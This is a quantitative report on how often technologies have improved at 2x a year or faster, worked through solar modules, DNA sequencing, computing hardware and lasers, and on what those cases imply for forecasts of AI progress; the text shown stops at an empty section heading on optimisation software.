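# Base rates of very rapid technological progress and what they imply for AI

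## What does it mean to give a base rate for technological progress?

Technologies improve at very different speeds. Most become cheaper by a few per cent a year, some never become cheaper, and a handful have halved in cost every year for a time. Artificial intelligence (AI) is currently among the fastest to improve. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI, found that the price of reaching a given score on six benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) fell by between 9x and 900x a year, depending on the score. The steepest drops came in the most recent year of its data, and Epoch AI is unsure whether they will persist. METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, estimated that their time horizon has doubled every 89 days since 2024. The time horizon here is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that a model completes with a 50% success rate.

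Anyone who has to plan around AI for the next five years needs a view on whether such rates can last. They can form one by studying AI's chips, budgets and algorithms, or by looking at how often technologies have improved this fast in the past and how many years the improvement lasted.

The historical question is about a base rate, which is the share of cases in a defined group, called the reference class, that have a given feature. Suppose a friend opens a restaurant in a town where 40 of the last 100 new restaurants closed within three years. The base rate of closure within three years is 40%. For someone who knows nothing else about the restaurant, 40% is also a sensible prior, which is the probability they give a claim before considering evidence specific to the case. Learning that the restaurant has a good cook would then lower the estimate, and learning that it has a bad lease would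 raise it.

The difficulty is choosing the group. The friend's restaurant is also a pizzeria, a business on a quiet street and its owner's first venture, and each of those groups has its own closure rate. AI likewise belongs to the groups of all technologies, information technologies, and technologies that have already improved very fast for several years. For the last group, the relevant rate is the share of very fast-improving technologies that stay fast, which differs from the share of all technologies that ever become that fast. Similarly, a restaurant that has been open for three years has a different chance of surviving its fourth than it had on opening day.

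### From a cost series to a yearly rate

Two prices and the number of years between them, T, are enough to calculate a rate:

- annual factor = (starting price ÷ final price)^(1/T)
- log rate = ln(annual factor)
- halving time in years = 0.693 ÷ log rate

The annual factor is how many times cheaper the technology becomes in a year, and 0.693 is the natural logarithm of 2. For example, Gapminder's *Solar panel price trend* (2023) lists solar modules at $31.88 per watt of capacity in 1980 and $0.73 in 2013, in constant dollars. The price fell more than 43-fold in 33 years, which gives an annual factor of 1.12x, a log rate of 0.11 and a halving time of about six years. For a measure that rises as the technology improves, such as components per chip, the ratio is inverted and the halving time becomes a doubling time.

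| Pace | Annual factor | Yearly fall in cost | Log rate | Halving time | Gain over five years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost falls 10% a year | 1.11x | 10% | 0.11 | 6.6 years | 1.7x |
| Moore's law (halving every two years) | 1.41x | 29% | 0.35 | 2 years | 5.7x |
| 2x a year | 2x | 50% | 0.69 | 1 year | 32x |
| 5x a year | 5x | 80% | 1.61 | 5.2 months | 3,125x |
| 10x a year | 10x | 90% | 2.30 | 3.6 months | 100,000x |
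| 50x a year | 50x | 98% | 3.91 | 2.1 months | about 310 million x |

Percentages are a poor guide to very fast progress. Annual cost declines of 90% and 98% look similar, but the first divides the cost by 10 each year and the second by 50, a fivefold difference. Percentages also depend on whether progress is measured in components per dollar or cost per component. Getting 41% more components for the same money is the same as a 29% fall in the cost of each.

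In this report, "very rapid" progress means an annual factor of at least 2x. Moore's law, the best-known case of fast progress, began at this threshold and then dropped below it. In 1965 Gordon Moore, then head of research at Fairchild Semiconductor, published a forecast based on a line through five data points from 1959 to 1964. According to the Computer History Museum's *1965*, he projected 65,000 components per chip by 1975, a doubling every 12 months. In *Progress In Digital Integrated Electronics*, Moore (1975) reported that complexity had doubled about every year, and expected the pace to slow to a doubling every two years by the end of the decade. A technology that passes 2x per year today is therefore improving faster than the version of Moore's law that people usually quote.

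Still, the 2x threshold is a choice, and lowering it to 1.41x per year would include several more kinds of computer hardware and raise the base rate. Duration matters as much as speed, since doubling every year produces a 2x gain after one year and a 1,024x gain after ten, so shorter and longer runs need separate counts.

Moore's reason for expecting a slowdown also shows why log rates are useful: they add where factors multiply. He split the roughly 65,000-fold gain since 1959 into larger chips (20-fold), finer lines (32-fold) and cleverer circuit and device design (about 100-fold). Over 16 years, these gains equal annual log rates of 0.187, 0.217 and 0.288, which add up to 0.69, or 2x a year. Moore thought cleverer design could add only another factor of four. Without gains from design, the log rate is 0.40, or 1.5x a year, close to the pace he forecast.

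### Moore's law and Wright's law

Moore wrote about chips, but later researchers found roughly exponential improvement in many products that have nothing to do with computing. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, state the generalised Moore's law as

p = p₀ · exp(μt)

where p₀ is the initial cost, t is time in years and μ is the yearly rate of change in log cost. For a technology that is getting cheaper μ is negative, and the log rate in the table above is −μ. Each technology has a μ of its own. Actual costs wander around the curve, so Farmer and Lafond add a random shock every year. The shocks accumulate, and a forecast made from the trend becomes less certain the further ahead it reaches.

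An older rule ties cost to production instead of the calendar. The aerospace engineer Theodore Wright observed in 1936, in a study of aeroplanes, that unit cost falls by a constant percentage with each doubling of cumulative production. In symbols,

p = p₀ · x^ω

where x is cumulative production as a multiple of its starting level and ω is a negative number. Every doubling multiplies cost by 2^ω. Our World in Data's *Learning curves* puts the fall for solar modules at 20% per doubling, an average over several studies. Its own end points, $106.09 per watt in 1976 and $0.377 in 2019 with nearly 21 doublings of installed capacity between them, work out at about 24%. (The page's worked note arrives at 19.3%, because it uses the price ratio per doubling as though it were the exponent.)

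The two laws coincide whenever cumulative production grows at a steady exponential rate. If log production rises by r each year, then μ = ωr. Solar capacity grew by some 40% a year over that period, so r is 0.34. With ω at −0.39, μ is −0.13, or a 1.14x improvement a year. Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017), in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, compared forecasts from both laws for 51 products and technologies. The two laws performed about equally well, because production of most of these technologies had grown at a fairly steady exponential rate.

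Past data therefore seldom show whether progress depends on time or on production. *Technological improvement rate estimates for all technologies* (2020) cites the economist William Nordhaus's finding that separating learning from progress that would have happened anyway is a basic statistical problem. The difference matters in practice when production stops growing exponentially, because costs would keep falling at the same rate under Moore's law but more slowly under Wright's law. Anyone who applies a yearly base rate to the future implicitly assumes that the production growth behind it will continue.

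### Coal, nuclear power and solar modules

μ can differ greatly between technologies that serve the same purpose, as Farmer and Lafond show by comparing coal, nuclear power and solar cells. The inflation-adjusted price of coal has fluctuated by a factor of about three over 150 years with no long-term trend, and their statistical test cannot distinguish it from a random walk with no drift. Nuclear power and solar cells both came into use in the late 1950s. Electricity from American nuclear plants has since become two or three times more expensive. A watt of solar capacity cost $256 in 1956 (about $1,910 in 2013 dollars) and $0.82 in 2013, a fall by a factor of about 2,330. Since 1980, the price has fallen by an average of about 10% a year.

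A forecaster in 1960 who took "new ways of making electricity" as the reference class had no reason to expect such a split. Even solar, the most successful of the three, does not come near the threshold for very rapid progress. In Gapminder's figures, solar modules improved by a factor of 1.86 in 2012, their best single year.

The coal result covers only the fuel, and coal-fired electricity has a more varied history. McNerney, Farmer and Trancik (2010), in *Historical Costs of Coal-Fired Electricity and Implications for the Future*, broke the cost of American coal power from 1882 to 2006 into its parts. The earliest plants turned less than 3% of the energy in coal into electricity. Average efficiency rose more than tenfold over 80 years and then stayed at 32–34%. The cost of building a plant fell from 1902 to 1970, rose until 1990, in part because of pollution controls, and then levelled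 off. For much of its history, coal power behaved like an improving technology, but it depended on a commodity that did not improve. The cost of that fuel limits how cheap the electricity can get. If fuel makes up about 40% of the total cost, as Farmer and Lafond estimate, then eliminating every other cost would make the electricity only 2.5 times cheaper.

### Three choices that change the rate

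A base rate for technological progress can track cost, which is what the maker spends, or price, which is what the buyer pays. The margin between them can widen or shrink for years. Solar modules sold for $4.11 a watt in 2004 and $4.15 in 2008, then fell to $0.73 by 2013. We can't tell from the prices alone whether the makers' costs also stayed flat until 2008. Most of Farmer and Lafond's data are costs and a few are prices, and they accept this mix as a source of noise.

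The rate also depends on how much of the total cost the figure covers. Our World in Data's *Solar photovoltaic module price* (2025) covers the panel but not installation, and Farmer and Lafond note that the rest of a solar system has become cheaper more slowly than the modules. The inflation adjustment matters too when costs change slowly. An error of two percentage points a year in the price index can make a slight improvement look like a slight decline, but it makes little difference for a technology whose cost halves every year.

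A rate of technological progress can be based on the price of a product as sold or on a constant-quality price, which is the price of a fixed level of performance, whichever product supplies it. Televisions are much better today than in 1950, so changes in the price of a television understate the progress. A kilowatt-hour of electricity is close to a fixed unit, but Farmer and Lafond point out that society now pays for cleaner and safer kilowatt-hours. They had no practical way to correct their whole dataset for quality, and dropping every questionable case would have left them with very little data.

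This choice is unusually important for AI, because a new model may sell at the old price and do far more. Researchers therefore fix a score on a test and track the cheapest way to reach it. The measured rate of decline depends on the test. *The Price of Progress* (2025), a study of what it costs to run language models at a given level of performance, cites earlier estimates that the cost of a correct answer fell 24.5x a year on one set of mathematics problems and 3.23x a year on another.

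**The rate depends on the start and end dates.** The average yearly change in log cost is the last log cost minus the first, divided by the number of years, so the values in between don't affect it. Two people with the same solar price series can therefore report very different rates by choosing different dates, as these calculations from Gapminder's prices show.

| Period | Price per watt at start | Price per watt at end | Annual factor |
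|---|---|---|---|
| 1975–1980 | $115.28 | $31.88 | 1.29x |
| 1980–2004 | $31.88 | $4.11 | 1.09x |
| 2004–2008 | $4.11 | $4.15 | 1.00x |
| 2008–2013 | $4.15 | $0.73 | 1.41x |
| 2013–2022 | $0.73 | $0.26 | 1.12x |
| 1975–2022 | $115.28 | $0.26 | 1.14x |

Between 2008 and 2013 solar modules kept pace with Moore's law, and in the four years before that they made no progress at all.

Estimates for AI vary even more with the dates chosen. Ziegler, Barnes and Chan (2025), with colleagues at METR, found that the time horizon of leading models had doubled about every seven months since 2019, which is 3.3x a year. The 89-day doubling time for the period since 2024 is equivalent to 17x a year. Before METR revised its set of test tasks, it had put the doubling time for the same period at 109 days, or 10x a year. These figures measure growth in time horizon rather than falls in cost, so they can't be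 compared directly with the solar figures.

Comparing AI's fastest two years with the 47-year average for solar modules makes those two years look more exceptional than they are, because almost every technology's best two years were well above its average. A fair comparison uses periods of the same length. If the AI period was chosen for its speed, the other technologies' fastest periods should be used too.

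## How fast did the cost of DNA sequencing fall?

DNA sequencing means reading the order of the four types of chemical unit, called bases, that make up a strand of DNA. A human genome has about three billion bases. From 2001 to 2022, the US National Human Genome Research Institute (NHGRI) tracked the cost of sequencing at the centres it funded. The cost per genome fell from $95,263,072 in September 2001 to $525 in 2022, which is about 181,000-fold in just under 21 years, or an average of 1.80-fold a year. The 2022 figure is from DataHub's *The evolution of DNA sequencing costs*, which takes it from NHGRI's dataset.

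Over its full length, then, the usual example of very rapid progress misses the 2x threshold. The average combines three quite different periods. Wetterstrand and LoTempio, in *The NHGRI Genome Sequencing Cost Curve*, list the values for each reporting period, and the rates below follow from them. (Their per-genome column slips by three rows from May 2016, so later values here come from their cost per million bases.)

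| Period | Cost per genome | Annual factor | Halving time | Annual factor per base read |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sept 2001 – Oct 2007 | $95.3 million to $7.15 million | 1.53x | 20 months | 1.53x |
| Oct 2007 – Oct 2011 | $7.15 million to $7,743 | 5.5x | 5 months | 8.2x |
| Oct 2011 – May 2022 | $7,743 to $525 | 1.29x | 2.7 years | 1.29x |
| Whole series | $95.3 million to $525 | 1.80x | 14 months | 1.94x |

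The middle period begins with the last value from the old machines, so it includes the switch to the new ones. If it instead begins in January 2008, with the first value from the new machines, the average fall is 4.9x a year. Either way, cost fell fastest at the start, dropping 21-fold in the year to October 2008, then 4.9-fold, 2.4-fold and 3.8-fold in the next three years. Those four years make up a fifth of the series but account for 56% of the fall in log cost. Without them, the average fall is 1.37x a year, slightly slower than Moore's law.

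The best-known case therefore has one four-year run in which cost fell more than 2x a year, and it fell more than 5x in only one of those years. Cost also fell quickly in a few isolated years. It halved in the year to October 2004 and fell 4.6-fold in the year to October 2015, but the decline slowed again straight afterwards both times. Cost did not fall especially fast before the series began either. According to NSF's *A chart showing the change in DNA sequencing costs*, reading a base cost about $10 in 1986 and $0.10 to $0.20 in 2001, a fall of 1.3x to 1.4x a year.

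While sequencing costs were falling fast, observers expected the rapid fall to continue. In 2009 the physician Alan Guttmacher told a genetics conference, "We have put Moore's law to shame", a remark quoted by November (2018) in *More than Moore's Mores*, a history of the comparison between genomics and computing. In October 2010, *IPF 2010* (2010), a conference report in Physics Today, described a tenfold annual fall in cost with "no signs of abating". Suzanne Wakelin of Illumina, the largest maker of sequencing machines, predicted a $1,000 genome within a couple of years.

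By then the cost was no longer falling tenfold a year. NHGRI's figure had fallen only 2.4-fold in the previous 12 months. At 10x a year, the cost of sequencing a genome would have fallen from $29,092 in October 2010 to about $3 in October 2014, but it fell only to $5,731. It came close to $1,000 in 2015 and didn't drop clearly below that until 2019.

### From capillaries to flow cells

NHGRI's figures up to October 2007 are for Sanger sequencing. No machine of the time could read a chromosome from end to end, so a laboratory first broke the DNA into fragments. It then copied each fragment many times, mixing in altered bases that stopped the copying wherever they were added. This produced partial copies of different lengths, each carrying a dye that identified its last base. An electric field pulled the copies through a thin capillary tube, with the shortest arriving first, and a detector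 read the sequence from the order of the colours.

Each capillary handled one fragment at a time and produced a read (an unbroken stretch of sequence) of 500 to 600 bases. Software then assembled the genome from overlapping reads. Running more capillaries side by side increased output, but each fragment still needed its own reaction and capillary run.

Second-generation machines removed that requirement. In Illumina's design, millions of DNA fragments stick to the glass surface of a chamber called a flow cell, and the machine copies each one in place to form a small cluster. It then washes dyed bases over the surface, each cluster takes up one base, and a camera photographs the colours. The machine removes the dye and repeats the cycle. After 100 cycles, the photographs record the first 100 bases of every fragment.

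One wash of chemicals now processed millions of fragments, so packing more clusters onto the surface cut the cost of each base. Rob Carlson, a biotechnology analyst who has collected such figures since 2000, measured the gain in bases read per person per day. His *DNA synthesis cost data* (2022) shows a rise from 200 million in 2007 to 17 billion in 2010, or 4.4x a year. These figures measure instrument output rather than cost, but their pace is close to NHGRI's.

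Reading DNA in parallel meant shorter reads. Early Illumina machines and the SOLiD system produced reads of 75 to 150 bases. Short reads are harder to place in the genome, so laboratories compensated by reading each part more often and comparing the reads with an existing human genome.

### What the NHGRI figure counts

NHGRI did not sequence a human genome every quarter and add up the bills. It took the average cost of reading a million bases at its centres, whatever organism they came from, and multiplied:

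cost per genome = cost per million bases × 3,000 × coverage

Here 3,000 is the length of the genome in millions of bases, and coverage is the average number of times the machines read each base. NHGRI assumed 6-fold coverage for Sanger machines, 10-fold for the 454 system (used only for the January 2008 data), and 30-fold for Illumina and SOLiD from April 2008. For September 2001, the cost per genome is $5,292.39 × 3,000 × 6, or about $95.3 million.

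Between October 2007 and October 2008, the cost of sequencing a base fell 104-fold, while the cost of sequencing a genome fell 21-fold because the change in coverage meant that a genome took five times as many bases. Over the fast period, the cost per base fell 8.2-fold a year and the cost per genome 5.5-fold. The genome figure is closer to a constant-quality cost because it accounts for short reads being worth less than long ones.

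Another change, by contrast, makes the fall look faster. From 2008, NHGRI assumed that the laboratory was re-sequencing, or comparing its reads with a known human genome instead of assembling one from scratch. NHGRI notes that a species without a reference genome would need higher coverage. If assembling a genome from scratch took twice the coverage, the cost would still have fallen by 4.6x a year in the fast period.

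The measured rate also depends on the date used for the switch to second-generation sequencing. Illumina (2025) dates its arrival to 2005, but Wetterstrand and LoTempio explain that the cost curve left out the new machines until 2008, so several years of development appear in the data as a sudden drop. Spreading the fall in cost over the six years from October 2005 to October 2011 gives a longer, less steep decline of 3.5x a year, which is perhaps a fairer measure of how quickly the technology itself improved.

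NHGRI included labour, chemicals, overheads, initial data processing and the cost of the machines spread over three years. It left out quality control, the development of new technology and all later analysis, such as assembling the reads or working out which variants matter to a patient. These omissions matter far more when a genome costs hundreds of dollars than when it costs millions. If the missing analysis had cost a constant $1,000 per genome, including it would slow the annual fall in cost only from 5.5x to 5.3x in the fast period, but from 1.29x to 1.18x after 2011.

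Hospitals pay for some of the work that NHGRI left out, and their total cost per genome is well above its 2022 figure. *The cost and cost-effectiveness of whole-exome and whole-genome sequencing*, a review of published studies, found detailed estimates of £2,114 to £4,423 per genome in 2024 prices, including data processing and clinical interpretation. At those costs, the improvement for hospitals has been much less than 181,000-fold.

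Starting from the total cost of the Human Genome Project also overstates how fast sequencing costs fell. Popular accounts often start there, at roughly $3 billion. According to NHGRI's breakdown, the US spent $2.7 billion on the project, which also paid for maps, new technology, research on other species and bioethics. The first human sequence itself cost between $500 million and $1 billion, and a second one in 2003 would have cost about $50 million. Measuring from $2.7 billion in 2003 to $525 in 2022 gives a fall of 2.3x a year, which would put the whole period over the very rapid threshold, but only by comparing the cost of a research programme with that of a laboratory run.

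Our World in Data notes that the series is in current dollars. Correcting for American inflation of about 2.4% a year would raise the overall factor only slightly, from 1.80x to 1.84x.

### Why did progress slow after 2011?

After 2011, sequencing costs fell slowly except during six months in 2015. They fell by a factor of 1.19 a year until April 2015, dropped from $4,211 to $1,245 by that October, and then fell by a factor of only 1.14 a year until May 2022, the same rate as solar module costs between 1975 and 2022. The six-month drop followed the release of Illumina's HiSeq X Ten and accounts for nearly half the fall in log cost since 2011.

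Many people blame a lack of competition. Wetterstrand and LoTempio record that Illumina quickly came to dominate production at NHGRI's centres, and that NHGRI stopped collecting figures on 454 and SOLiD at the start of 2013. In *Illumina's takeover of PacBio raises competition concerns*, Britain's competition regulator, the CMA, later put Illumina's share at about 80% of the world market and 90% of the British one. The takeover would have removed one of Illumina's few remaining rivals. The US Federal Trade Commission also opposed it in December 2019, and described Illumina as a monopolist after the companies gave up the deal.

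Illumina's market power can affect NHGRI's cost figures because the sequencing centres' costs included the prices they paid Illumina for machines and chemicals. If Illumina found a cheaper way to make a flow cell but kept its price the same, the figures would not show the saving. *Implementing whole genome and transcriptome sequencing for cancer patients in routine healthcare*, a detailed costing of one clinical service, found that consumables, especially flow cells, were the main expense. Handling more patients reduced the cost of staff and equipment per case but left the cost of consumables per case about the same.

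The timing only partly fits this explanation. The rapid fall in cost ended in late 2011, when NHGRI's centres were still reporting costs for machines from three makers. That first slowdown more plausibly had a technical cause. Laboratories could switch only once from sequencing one fragment per lane to sequencing millions on a surface. Further savings had to come from denser surfaces, faster cameras and cheaper chemicals, each of which reduced the cost by less.

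But sequencing had not reached a hard limit. The HiSeq X Ten cut costs by two-thirds with largely unchanged chemistry, by running many instruments in parallel. Later, Ultima Genomics, a Californian company, replaced the flow cell with an open silicon wafer that spins under fixed cameras. That a newcomer could use so much less reagent suggests that the high cost of sequencing in the late 2010s was partly due to the design and pricing of the dominant product. Technical limits probably ended the rapid fall in costs, and weak competition then helped to keep costs up after 2015. Comparing Illumina's margins per genome with the NHGRI series would test this directly, but nobody has published that comparison.

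Wright's law, which links cost to cumulative production, suggests that the growth of production also affected how fast the cost fell. Wetterstrand and LoTempio list the total number of bases that NHGRI's centres had produced by each date. The cost per base fell by 40% with each doubling of that total in the Sanger years, and did so again from October 2011 to May 2022. The yearly rate was lower in the later period because the total was growing more slowly, at 1.4x a year instead of 1.8x. Only the years from 2007 to 2011 were exceptional, with a fall of 58% per doubling.

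The match is striking, but it can't show that production drove costs. NHGRI's sequencing budget peaked at about $199 million a year in the early 2000s and had fallen to $60 million by 2020. A centre with a shrinking budget can expand output only if sequencing gets cheaper, so falling costs may have driven production instead. The centres also produced only part of the world's sequencing output.

### Prices in 2025 and 2026

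NHGRI's series stops in 2022. Wetterstrand and LoTempio doubt that a single curve will replace it, because laboratories now use different machines to produce different kinds of genome sequence. Later evidence comes from price surveys, posted rates and company announcements, which vary in reliability.

Companies began announcing cheaper sequencing as the series ended. Axios' *There's a new competition for faster, cheaper DNA sequencing* (2022) reported Illumina's estimate that a genome cost about $600 in September 2022. A press report quoted in *Progress links and tweets, 2022-10-05* (2022) noted that some of Illumina's patents were expiring that year, that the Chinese company MGI had begun selling machines in the United States and that Ultima was promising a $100 genome. Illumina promised a $200 genome with its own new machine, and by August 2025 it listed $200 as the current price. That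 is a fall from $600 to $200 in three years, or about 1.4x a year. The price fell as rivals entered the market, as the market-power explanation would predict, but Illumina's new machine was also a technical advance.

Carlson bases the latest point in his price survey on Ultima's UG 100. In *DNA Synthesis and Sequencing Costs and Productivity for 2025* (2025), he says the machine can sequence more than 30,000 human genomes a year at 30-fold coverage, and that each run takes about an hour of human work to start.

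Posted rates at a university laboratory give a better idea of what customers pay. The University of Minnesota Genomics Center (UMGC) runs Ultima's newer UG200 and charges outside customers $3,688 for a full wafer at its slowest service level. A wafer produces 10 to 12 billion reads of about 300 bases, enough for 33 to 40 genomes at 30-fold coverage, or $92 to $111 per genome. In 2025 the laboratory loaded 24 human samples on each wafer of the older UG 100, and the first 161 samples had an average coverage of 43.8-fold, according to UMGC's *Ultima UG100 WGS*. That output would have covered 35 genomes per wafer at 30-fold, which supports the estimate of 33 to 40.

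A fall from $525 in 2022 to about $100 in 2026 is 1.4x to 1.5x a year, roughly the pace of Moore's law. This overstates the fall, because UMGC charges separately for preparing the DNA, and a customer who fills only part of a wafer pays more per genome. UMGC also quotes $60 a genome for the sequencing reagents alone, but that figure is the least comparable with NHGRI's, which included labour, machines and overheads.

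The cheaper genome may also be less accurate. Illumina (2025) compared its NovaSeq X with Ultima's UG 100 and objected that Ultima measures accuracy on a subset that leaves out 4.2% of the genome. On the full benchmark, Illumina found that the UG 100 made six times as many single-base errors and 22 times as many errors in small insertions and deletions. This is a competitor's internal analysis, so it needs independent confirmation. If it holds up, part of the recent fall in price reflects lower quality.

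PacBio sells long-read sequencing. *Everything you need to know from ASHG25* (Vilella, 2025) reports that the company is targeting under $300 per genome at scale. These genomes cost more than Ultima's, but long reads can be easier to place in the genome and to assemble without a reference. Ultima Genomics says the UG200 has twice the output and half the running time of the UG 100. Neither company's claim comes with independent cost data over time.

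### Writing DNA became cheaper much more slowly

Laboratories also make DNA to order. They build short strands, called oligos, one base at a time and join them into whole genes. Carlson has tracked the prices of both oligos and genes, which can be compared with NHGRI's sequencing costs for the years when the figures overlap.

| Price or cost per million bases | 2003 | 2017 | Annual factor |
|---|---|---|---|
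| Reading DNA (NHGRI) | $2,231 | $0.02 | 2.3x |
| Gene synthesis (Carlson) | $4 million | $20,000 | 1.46x |
| Short oligos (Carlson) | $150,000 | $50,000 | 1.08x |

The cost of gene synthesis fell quickly by ordinary standards, a little faster than Moore's law, while the cost of oligos barely fell. Their costs followed these different paths although sequencing, gene synthesis and oligo synthesis all work with DNA, often for the same customers.

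Carlson's explanation is largely economic. A company that designs a new gene may need many versions while it experiments, but once it has the final sequence it can grow as many copies as it wants from a single piece of DNA. Demand for synthesis grew only about as fast as prices fell, so the industry's revenue hardly increased in the decade before 2022, while sequencing boomed. Many synthesis suppliers sold below cost and went bankrupt. Carlson notes that prices in such a market could even rise once the survivors could no longer afford to lose money.

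Carlson's synthesis prices are rougher than NHGRI's costs. He collected many of them by telephone, and some companies were selling at a loss, so a low price may reflect a struggling business more than a better process. The prices may also miss recent progress. Suppliers can now make oligos in tiny volumes on arrays, and Carlson has heard price estimates from $0.00001 to $0.001 per base, which is 50 to 5,000 times lower than the 2017 price in the table. He has not been able to narrow that range, and no manufacturer has released performance figures for a new synthesis machine since 2008.

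## Which other technologies have improved very rapidly?

Few technologies have improved as quickly as DNA sequencing, and most of them are in computing and optics. Some of the figures for these technologies measure costs or prices, and others measure records, meaning the best performance anyone has achieved at any expense. A record can jump when a laboratory builds a single exceptional device, even if nothing that people buy becomes cheaper.

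### The cost of computation

The longest series covers the cost of arithmetic. Nordhaus (2007), in *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing*, compared the prices and speeds of 253 computing devices, ending with the personal computers of 2006. On his scale, a person who adds two five-digit numbers in seven seconds and multiplies them in 80 seconds has a speed of 1. The cost of owning and running a machine, divided by its speed, fell by a factor of about seven trillion between 1850 and 2006.

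No single test works over that whole range, because the early machines could do little except add. Nordhaus therefore linked a series of tests into a chained index, which could have drifted over time. As a check, a colleague ran 100 billion multiplications and a trillion additions on a modern PC. The PC was 470 billion times as fast as a person by that direct test and 410 billion times as fast by the chained index.

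Coyle and Hampton (2023), in *Twenty-first century progress in computing*, extended the work to 2022, but for processors instead of whole computers. (They print base-10 logarithms under a heading of per cent per year, and the table below converts them to annual factors.)

| Period | What became cheaper | Annual factor |
|---|---|---|
| 1850–1945 | Calculation by hand or machine | 1.01x |
| 1945–1955 | Computers | 1.57x |
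| 1955–1965 | Computers | 1.53x |
| 1965–1975 | Computers | 1.44x |
| 1975–1985 | Computers | 1.24x |
| 1985–1995 | Computers | 2.10x |
| 1995–2006 | Computers | 1.84x |
| 2000–2005 | Processors | 1.57x |
| 2005–2015 | Processors | 1.23x |
| 2015–2022 | Processors | 1.03x |

Only 1985–1995 passes the 2x threshold, and measurement error could account for the small margin. On WorldBench, a magazine's test of everyday PC programs, performance per dollar rose 1.7x a year from 1992 to 2002, compared with 1.9x on Nordhaus's index. How long the rapid progress lasted is more impressive than its peak rate. From 1980 to 2006, the cost of computation fell by an average of 1.9x a year, or a factor of about 17 million in total.

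People who bought computers saw much slower progress. Between 1969 and 2004, the official American price index for computers fell by a factor of 1.26 a year relative to other prices, while Nordhaus's estimate of the cost of computation fell by a factor of about 1.66 a year. Part of the gap arises because the price of a computer also covers parts that don't compute. In late 2005, a Dell PC cost $809, and its processor accounted for $218 of that.

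The slowdown after 2005 began when it became harder to speed up chips without overheating them. For decades, making a transistor 30% shorter had let it switch about 40% faster and use half the power, so engineers could pack more transistors onto a chip and run them faster without overheating it. This stopped working around 2004, when higher speeds began to need disproportionately more power, according to *Measuring Moore's Law* (Flamm, 2020). Manufacturers responded by putting several processors on each chip, but the extra processors speed up a program only if programmers can split its work into parts that run at the same time. On standard tests of non-mathematical programs, the performance of Intel's desktop processors rose 58% a year from 1995 to 2000, about a third a year from 2000 to 2004, and 17% a year from 2005 to 2016.

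Progress in graphics processors (GPUs), which do many simple calculations at once, slowed less. Their cost of computation fell by a factor of 1.39 a year from 2006 to 2015 and 1.21 a year from 2015 to 2022, according to Coyle and Hampton's figures. Even for work that suits a GPU, the cost of computation has recently fallen more slowly than Moore's law would imply.

### Transistors, memory chips and hard disks

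Moore reported that the number of components on the most complex chips doubled every year from 1959 to 1975. Costs fell more slowly. In Farmer and Lafond's data, transistors became 1.65x cheaper per year over 38 years, DRAM (the standard working memory of computers) 1.57x over 37 years, and hard disks 1.79x over 20 years.

These technologies did improve more than 2x in some individual years. For hard disks, the standard deviation of yearly changes in log cost is 0.32. If these changes are normally distributed, as Farmer and Lafond assume, the cost of hard disks would more than halve in about a third of years. The same calculation gives about a quarter of years for DRAM and a fifth for transistors.

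Flamm breaks the cost of a transistor into two parts:

cost per transistor = cost of processing a unit of silicon area × area per transistor

Each new generation of manufacturing equipment made the smallest features about 30% narrower, which halved the area of a transistor. Processing costs per unit of area stayed roughly constant because manufacturers periodically moved to larger silicon wafers. New generations arrived every three years until the mid-1990s and every two years after that, so smaller features alone cut the cost per transistor by 1.26x a year at first and 1.41x a year later. Better circuit designs reduced it further.

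The move to larger wafers stopped after about 2002, and an expected switch to 450-millimetre wafers never happened. Intel's figures show the effect. Between 2002 and 2014 the area of a transistor fell more than 20-fold, but the cost of processing each unit of area rose 2.5-fold, so the cost of a transistor fell only about ninefold, or 1.20x a year.

It is harder to say when the decline slowed for the rest of the industry. Companies that pay others to make their chips complained from 2012 that transistors were becoming more expensive, and a Samsung manager said the same of its 14-nanometre generation. But Intel reported its fastest fall in cost, 22% a year, for its own 14-nanometre chips. Flamm questions Intel's data because they show transistor area shrinking by exactly the same percentage in five successive generations, which looks more like a fitted trend than measurements. Intel also slowed,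 as the gap between its generations grew from two years to about five.

Memory chips provide a better check because they are standard products. Flamm's index for 1974–1999 tracks the price of chips of a given capacity, so it holds quality constant. DRAM became 1.84x cheaper a year from 1974 to 1980 and 1.77x from 1980 to 1985. The pace then dropped to 1.33x and 1.21x in the next two five-year periods, and recovered to 1.87x between 1995 and 1999. The Bank of Korea's export price index fell by a factor of 1.61 a year from 2005 to 2011, then rose about 2% a year until 2016.

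Progress in DRAM therefore slowed twice, and the first time it recovered fully. The flat prices after 2011 may partly reflect weaker competition, since Samsung, Hynix and Micron made most of the world's DRAM by then. Weaker competition can keep prices up while costs fall, as it may have done in DNA sequencing.

Hard disks store data as tiny magnetised regions on a spinning platter, so their progress didn't come from smaller transistors. Their cost fell by a factor of 1.79 a year, or roughly 60,000-fold over the 20 years of data. It has fallen much more slowly since about 2010. Floods in Thailand shut several disk factories in 2011 and temporarily pushed prices up, and manufacturers found it harder to keep shrinking the magnetised regions without losing data.

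### Laser diodes, optical fibre and light intensity

Laser diodes are chip-sized lasers used in CD players and to send signals through optical fibre. In Farmer and Lafond's data, their price fell by a factor of 1.43 a year over 13 years, or about 75 in total. With so few years and a volatility of 0.29, the underlying annual factor could plausibly be from 1.2 to 1.7. The series is too short to show whether the pace lasted.

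The usual measure of progress in the fibre itself is the record for a link's data rate multiplied by the distance the signal travels. A link carrying one gigabit per second over 100 kilometres has a value of 100. *Examples of Progress for a Particular Technology Stopping* (2023), by AI Impacts, a research group that studies past technologies for clues about AI, covers this record from 1975 to 2000. The record kept rising except for a stall between 1985 and 1990. The paper gives no annual rate, so fibre can't be ranked against the other cases here. Even a ranking would reveal little about cost, because the measure leaves out what the link cost to build.

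Peak light intensity, a measure of the brightest light produced artificially, had the fastest sustained growth of any case in this section. The record didn't change from 1943 to 1960. Lasers then raised it by ten orders of magnitude (ten billion times) in 16 years, an average of 4.2x a year. It didn't rise from 1976 to 1995, so the average from 1960 to 1995 was 1.9x a year.

An earlier summary by AI Impacts puts growth between 1943 and 2008 at "roughly 190% per year". Taken literally, that means 2.9x a year and a total gain of 30 orders of magnitude. The record had gained only ten by 1995, so it would have needed another 20 in the next 13 years. AI Impacts more likely meant that each year's value was 190% of the previous year's, or 1.9x a year. That implies a total gain of about 18 orders of magnitude, eight of them after 1995. If so, the record grew rapidly a second time, by about 4x a year,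 once the plateau ended.

Laser intensity is a clear example of a record improving much faster than any useful service. A laser can reach an extreme intensity by concentrating its light on a tiny spot for a tiny fraction of a second. Lighting a room or a street did not become ten billion times cheaper between 1960 and 1976.

### Optimisation software

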